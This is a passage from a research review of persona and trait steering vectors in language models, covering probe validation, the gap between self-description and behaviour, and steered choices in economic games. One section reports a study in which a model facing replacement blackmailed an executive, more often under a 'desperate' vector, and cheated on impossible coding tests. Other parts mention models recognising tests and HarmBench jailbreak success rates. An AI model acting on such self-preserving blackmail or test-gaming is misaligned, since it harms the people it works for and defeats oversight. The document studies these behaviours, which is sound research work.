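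| Equal lengths, layer 16 | 36.5 (−40.1) | 97.0 | 46.2 (−25.7) | 94.5 |
| Equal lengths, layer 20 | 56.4 (−20.1) | 75.9 | 49.2 (−22.7) | 87.6 |

Expression fell by at least 15 points with every method, and orthogonalising the vectors did not prevent the loss. This agrees better with Zeng and colleagues, who found that many pairs of traits interfere with each other, than with Feng and colleagues. Their vector arithmetic succeeded, but they tested fewer combinations of broader traits.

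The equal-lengths method kept the text coherent largely because it used weaker steering. Its shared strength was twice the average length of the vectors at that layer, so averaging two vectors added each at about one average length. When the researchers tuned vectors individually, they searched strengths up to about five times a vector's length. With four traits, the same formula adds each vector at half the average length, so the traits should be expressed less strongly and the text should be more coherent, even if the traits don't interfere with each other.

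On the emails and summaries, coherence rose with the equal-lengths method as the number of traits grew to four, while the other methods became incoherent. Trait expression fell with every method, and with four traits most methods produced none on average. The equal-lengths method at layer 20 gave the best balance of coherence and expression in Qwen, and the tuned mean did in Llama. Raising the shared strength with each added trait would show how much of the drop in expression comes from weaker steering, but it adds another setting to tune.

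Subbiah and colleagues warn that trait vectors may also be unreliable for monitoring text from other tasks. The concern is reasonable, but their experiments tested steering, not monitoring. A vector that fails to make a model write formal emails might still detect a formal tone in an email.

### Validating a probe for a new setting

Before using a probe in a new setting, a developer has to decide what counts as a correct reading. For a truth probe, the labels could record whether each claim is true or whether the persona goes on to endorse it. The test has to include claims on which these labels differ, because a probe can do well on uncontroversial statements under either definition.

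The test set also needs examples from the new setting both with and without the trait, such as assertive and unassertive pirates. The developer can then check separately how well the probe ranks the examples and how many false alarms it raises at the old cut-off. A probe that ranks well but raises many false alarms needs a new cut-off, while one that ranks poorly needs a new direction. Ruling out rare errors takes many examples, since a probe that raises no false alarms on 300 independent trait-absent examples could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level.

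Gilg and colleagues compare the probe's predictions with the old persona's preferences, which helps show whether the probe responds to the new persona at all. Training a probe in the new setting shows how much better a probe could do there, and a classifier given only the text shows whether the activations add information beyond the text. Building the direction twice in the same setting, as Yoo and colleagues did in English and in Swahili, shows how much disagreement to expect from noise.

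The final test should use personas, languages and tasks that the developer did not use to fit the probe or choose its cut-off. The fine-tuned sadist shows that results with prompted characters don't necessarily apply to characters trained into the weights, so the developer should repeat the test after any further training. If the direction will also be used for steering, it needs a separate steering test in the new setting. That test should check that the output stays coherent and compare the direction with random vectors and with a vector built in the new setting.

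## Whether steering changes conduct, and what else it changes

Steering can change how a model answers a questionnaire, what tone it writes in, or what it chooses to do, and one of these can change without the others. A model steered towards agreeableness might call itself considerate and write warmly, then keep all the money in a game where it could share some. Most steering experiments measure self-description or an LLM judge's impression of the text. In the few that measure choices, steering can change them substantially, but the judge's impression is a poor guide to the size of the change and sometimes to its direction. Steering can also affect behaviour the researchers did not target, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests.

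### Self-description and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in 12 chat models, ranging from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o. The models filled in a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. They then did text versions of tasks that psychologists use with people:

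- *Risk-taking*: decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when some earn points and others lose them.
- *Sycophancy*: answer a moral dilemma, then answer it again after a user states the opposite opinion.
- *Stereotyping*: match the names of different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- *Honesty*: give a confidence rating for factual answers, which the researchers compared with the model's accuracy and with a second rating.

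Each model completed every test under 27 combinations of system prompt, sampling temperature and repetition. The researchers checked whether higher trait scores went with the behaviour that human studies would predict. Only about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the predicted direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across all associations, significant or not, the share in the predicted direction was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, the only one of the three clearly above chance.

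These correlations are a weak test because they depend on variation within each model. If a model is equally sycophantic under all 27 settings, even a perfectly accurate self-description cannot predict the random differences between runs.

Persona prompts provide a better test because they change the trait deliberately. Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable, using three prompting methods, and measured how well each outcome distinguished these runs from the default ones. An increase of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had been given the persona prompt by about 37 to 81. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by only 0.95 to 1.38. The comparison is rough because the self-rating analysis also included the other trait scores. A persona with high self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had no significant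 effect on risk-taking.

The choice of tasks may explain part of this gap. A considerate person can keep a moral judgement when someone disagrees, so a model could become more agreeable without becoming more sycophantic.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues therefore tried a more specific questionnaire in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026). Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a particular behaviour, while stated intentions about that behaviour correlate with it much more strongly. The researchers asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for each task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully. The table gives the average correlation between these answers and behaviour.

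| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the best Big Five traits correlated with these behaviours at only 0.06–0.07. But the comparison favours the specific questionnaire, which describes a policy such as avoiding losses. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tend to adopt a policy after being asked to evaluate it, so the questions can influence the behaviour they are supposed to predict. Separate conversations remove this influence, and only two of the 11 models kept a reliably positive correlation in that setup.

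Adding personas, using 30 character descriptions, made self-descriptions more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But it did not restore their correlation with behaviour, which fell to 0.38 for honesty and rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy.

Questionnaires designed for people could still be the problem, so Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote one about habits typical of chat models, such as unnecessary refusals and disclaimers. He gave it to 25 models and had 151 people and three LLM judges rate the models' ordinary replies. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average, while the human and LLM ratings correlated at 0.51. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap between self-description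 and behavior across 25 models, even though its scenarios came directly from the questionnaire statements.

One of Contreras's results also raises doubts about LLM judges. On responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but at 0.18 with people's. The difference is barely statistically significant. If it is real, researchers who check a steered model's questionnaire scores against an LLM judge's ratings may find closer agreement than they would with people's ratings.

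### Altruism in one-shot games

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) measured choices directly. They used the persona-vector pipeline to build vectors for altruism, forgiveness, and expectations of other people in Qwen 2.5 7B. For altruism, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charity and helping colleagues. The model answered each dilemma under five instructions that favoured self-sacrifice and five that favoured self-interest. Sun and Zhang steered at layer 20 of 28.

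They then had the model play six games, including these four:

- *Dictator*: the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say.
- *Ultimatum*: the model proposes how to split $100, and both players get nothing if the other rejects the offer.
- *Trust*: whatever the model sends is tripled, and the other player decides how much to return.
- *Apology*: the model has cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay back.

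The model stated a decision and briefly justified it. The consequences were hypothetical because no money changed hands and the other player existed only in the prompt.

In the Dictator game, the model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the altruism vector at α = 3. Its offers also rose in the Ultimatum and Apology games. Its justifications in the Dictator game changed too, with "kind" rising from 0.02 uses per reply without steering to 1.1 at α = 3, and "utility" falling from 0.2 to 0.02.

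The Dictator game is the best of these tests of altruism, because the other player can neither reject the offer nor repay it. In the Ultimatum game, even a selfish player might offer more to avoid a rejection. The vector also transfers to some extent, since it came from replies to moral dilemmas rather than from games about dividing money.

Steering away from altruism worked less well. Choices became slightly more selfish down to α = −2, but beyond that the offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one line. Steering may also have damaged the model. At extreme strengths, replies became less coherent, sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and gave reasons that did not match the decision. When the normal gift is $15 out of $100, random errors can raise it much further than they can lower it.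 Such errors could also inflate the effect of positive steering, and the paper reports no tests with random vectors to show by how much.

Instructions that favoured altruism increased giving in the Dictator game, much as positive steering did. Persona prompts can therefore change choices that closely match the trait, and the weak effects that Han and colleagues found may not apply to such cases.

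### When the words and the choice diverge

In the Apology game, GPT-4.1-mini's altruism rating tripled between α = 0 and α = 5, but the payment rose by only 50%. These relative increases depend on the starting values, so comparing them can exaggerate the gap. For example, the rating could have risen from 20 to 60 and the payment from $50 to $75, which would be increases of 40 and 25 points on 100-point scales.

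The forgiveness vector produced a clearer divergence between the model's wording and its choices. Sun and Zhang tested it in eight scenarios, most of which involved a player who had behaved badly. GPT-4.1-mini rated the replies as more forgiving as α increased, but the model's choices became less forgiving in the trust, costly-punishment and partner-choice scenarios. In the trust scenarios, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent around $30 as a cautious first step. Without steering, its replies more often expressed sympathy for the other player's difficulties and mentioned the possible gain from investing.

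Some of these choices measure forgiveness poorly. A player who sends less after a betrayal may have forgiven it but still expect to lose the money. In the partner-choice scenario, the less reliable candidate had cheated other people, not the model, so the model had nothing to forgive. Costly punishment is a better measure. In that scenario, the other player had taken an extra $15, and the model could pay $5 to make that player lose $15. Paying brings the model no benefit in a game played once, so more frequent punishment is hard to reconcile with forgiveness.

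The prompts used to build the vector may explain the mismatch. They told the model to encourage second chances and reconciliation, so the vector could have captured the language of such advice without making the model act on it.

A model may also cooperate because it expects others to cooperate. Sun and Zhang studied this by rewriting the scenarios so that the model predicted what the other player would do. The vectors for expectations changed these predictions more than the vectors for the model's own altruism and forgiveness did, which suggests that expectations about others are partly separate from the model's own traits. Expectations matter in the Trust game but should not affect giving in the Dictator game, so applying the expectation vector to both would show whether it changes choices only in the Trust game.

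### Big Five vectors in a repeated game

In a repeated game, players can also retaliate, forgive and build a reputation. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) steered Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, while it played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma (*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*). Each player serves one year in prison if both cooperate and three if both defect. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves five years. The table compares median results for the unsteered model and the same model steered towards agreeableness.

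| Behaviour | Unsteered | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a player who always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Cooperates after a random player returns to cooperating | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Defects after a random player defects | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Breaks its announced intention, altruistic opponent | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Breaks its announced intention, selfish opponent | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Against a player who always defects, each cooperative move adds two years to the model's sentence, so cooperating in 44% of rounds would add almost nine years over a game. When both players were steered towards agreeableness, they served 60% fewer years in total than an unsteered pair. Together, two players serve six years a round if both defect and two if both cooperate, so they would have to cooperate in nearly every round to achieve that reduction. But across all pairings, players steered towards agreeableness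 or conscientiousness had the worst individual results.

Ong and colleagues interpret the drop in broken announcements as greater honesty. But a player who always announces cooperation and always cooperates would score perfectly without facing a conflict between honesty and self-interest. A better measure would be how often the model announced a defection before defecting.

These changes are large, and they are measured by counting moves, so they don't depend on a judge's impression of the text. But the evidence comes from one model and one set of payoffs, and the paper doesn't compare the vectors with prompts or random vectors. The model also reasoned in writing before each move, so steering may have changed the moves by changing that reasoning.

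The agreeableness vector reduced retaliation, whereas Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector made costly punishment more common. The models and games differ, but the contrast shows that a vector's name is not enough to predict which choices it will change.

### Conduct that changes without a visible change in tone

Experiments with emotion vectors suggest that steering can also change conduct without leaving visible signs in the text. Emotions are passing states, so this is only indirect evidence about traits. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test where an AI assistant learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The unsteered model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding a "desperate" vector with 5% of the average activation's length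 raised this to 72%, and adding a "calm" vector lowered it to 0%. This test used an earlier, unreleased snapshot because the final version too often recognised that it was being tested. In another experiment, the model had to write code to pass tests that were impossible to pass without cheating. Changing the strength of the desperate vector from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to 70%. In one printed example of steering with this vector, the model exploits a pattern in the tests, but its reasoning reads as methodical, with no clear sign of desperation. Steering away from calm, by contrast, produced outbursts in capitals. Happy and sad vectors both reduced blackmail, so a general disturbance of the activations is unlikely to explain the increase under desperation. The claim that the text shows no emotion is based on the researchers' own reading. Asking other people to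 distinguish steered from unsteered transcripts would be a stricter test.

### Preventative steering during fine-tuning

Steering a model while it writes can make it less safe. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that a model steered towards joy complied with more harmful requests. Preventative steering instead adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. The aim is for the model to learn from the data without picking up that trait.

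Adding a trait during training can leave less of it afterwards, as a simplified example shows. Suppose fitting the training examples requires a projection of 5 on the sycophancy vector, and the model's activations currently project to 2. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to supply the missing 3. If the researchers add 3 through steering, the weights don't need to supply any of it, and the projection returns to 2 once they remove the vector. If they add only 1, training changes the weights to supply the other 2, and the projection is 4 after they remove the vector. Adding more than 3 could push the weights in the opposite direction.

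Chen and Arditi recommended the method in 2025 because it preserves MMLU scores. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also preserves refusals of harmful requests. They fine-tuned three chat models on data that teaches either sycophancy or hallucination, using steering strengths from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. Models trained without steering showed 89–100% trait expression. The table gives trait expression at strength 3 and the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a set of attacks designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

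| Training data | Model | Trait expression at strength 3 | Attack success, strength 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| | Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| | Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |

Coherence stayed level or rose slightly, and MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths, so neither measure would have revealed the change in refusals.

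In models fine-tuned on the hallucination data, steering reduced harmful replies much more than hallucination. Fine-tuning on these data had probably weakened refusals, since attack success without steering was 61–91%, compared with 8–48% for the sycophancy data. Training a model to invent answers may also train it not to decline requests. If the hallucination vector includes this tendency to answer, adding the vector during training would supply some of the tendency, so the weights would learn less of it. Tang and colleagues likewise suggest that much of the improvement comes from counteracting the effects of fine-tuning. Attack success for the original chat models would show whether steering only restored their refusals or made them refuse more than before fine-tuning.

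More refusals are also not always an improvement, since the models may have started refusing harmless requests too. XSTest, another of the benchmarks, includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but the audit reports results only for its unsafe prompts.

Safety worsened in some of the sycophancy runs. In Llama, attack success rose by 3.7 points, a relative increase of about 46%, although compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen 2.5 14B, compliance with those prompts rose from 42% to 59%, while the HarmBench score did not change and the score on StrongREJECT, a third safety benchmark, fell from 67% to 61%, which is an improvement. A developer who used only one of these benchmarks could conclude that the same steering made a model safer, less safe or neither.

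Each result comes from a single training run, without confidence intervals. The large drops in hallucination are unlikely to be chance, because they appear in all three models and scores on two benchmarks show the same downward trend across a series of separately trained versions. The small changes in sycophancy are much less certain. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show whether Llama's 3.7-point increase exceeds the normal variation between runs. The researchers chose the steering layer for Qwen 2.5 14B by scaling from the 7B model instead of searching for the best one, so a different layer might give different results.

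The audit doesn't show whether preventative steering is better than steering during generation. Steering during generation lowered trait expression below 6% in every model, but Tang and colleagues applied it to the original chat models, which started at 4–34%. They also did not run the safety benchmarks with this method.

### Testing for a change of disposition

A disposition should lead to different answers in different situations. An altruistic player gives more in the Dictator game but takes fewer fish in the overfishing game, where two players share a lake and the stock collapses if they take too many. A vector that only made the model write larger numbers would increase both the gift and the catch. Sun and Zhang report amounts for the three games in which a larger number is more generous. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma also increased, which makes it less likely that the vector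 only raises numbers, but the overfishing results would test this directly.

The steered model's choices should also depend on how much it costs to help the other player. One could test this by changing the Dictator game so that each dollar the model gives becomes either three dollars or fifty cents for the other player. Someone who cares about the other player's welfare has more reason to give in the first version. If the steered model gave $55 in both, it might be producing answers that look generous regardless of what the gift achieves.

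To control for tone separately, researchers could collect warm and cold replies that make the same choice and build a vector from the difference. If adding this tone vector also increased giving, the altruism vector might work largely through its effect on the wording. If the altruism vector still increased giving after they removed the tone direction from it, tone alone would be an unlikely explanation. They could also ask for the decision without a justification, so that the model has no written argument of its own to follow.

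Finally, the model's choice should have effects beyond its reply. Yap's count of tool calls is closer to this than a hypothetical gift, because the count records what an agent does during its task. To test altruism, researchers could give an agent limited computing time and let it finish its own task or help another agent with theirs. They could then measure how much time it gave away and count the tasks each agent completed, without asking the steered model or an LLM judge how altruistic it had been.
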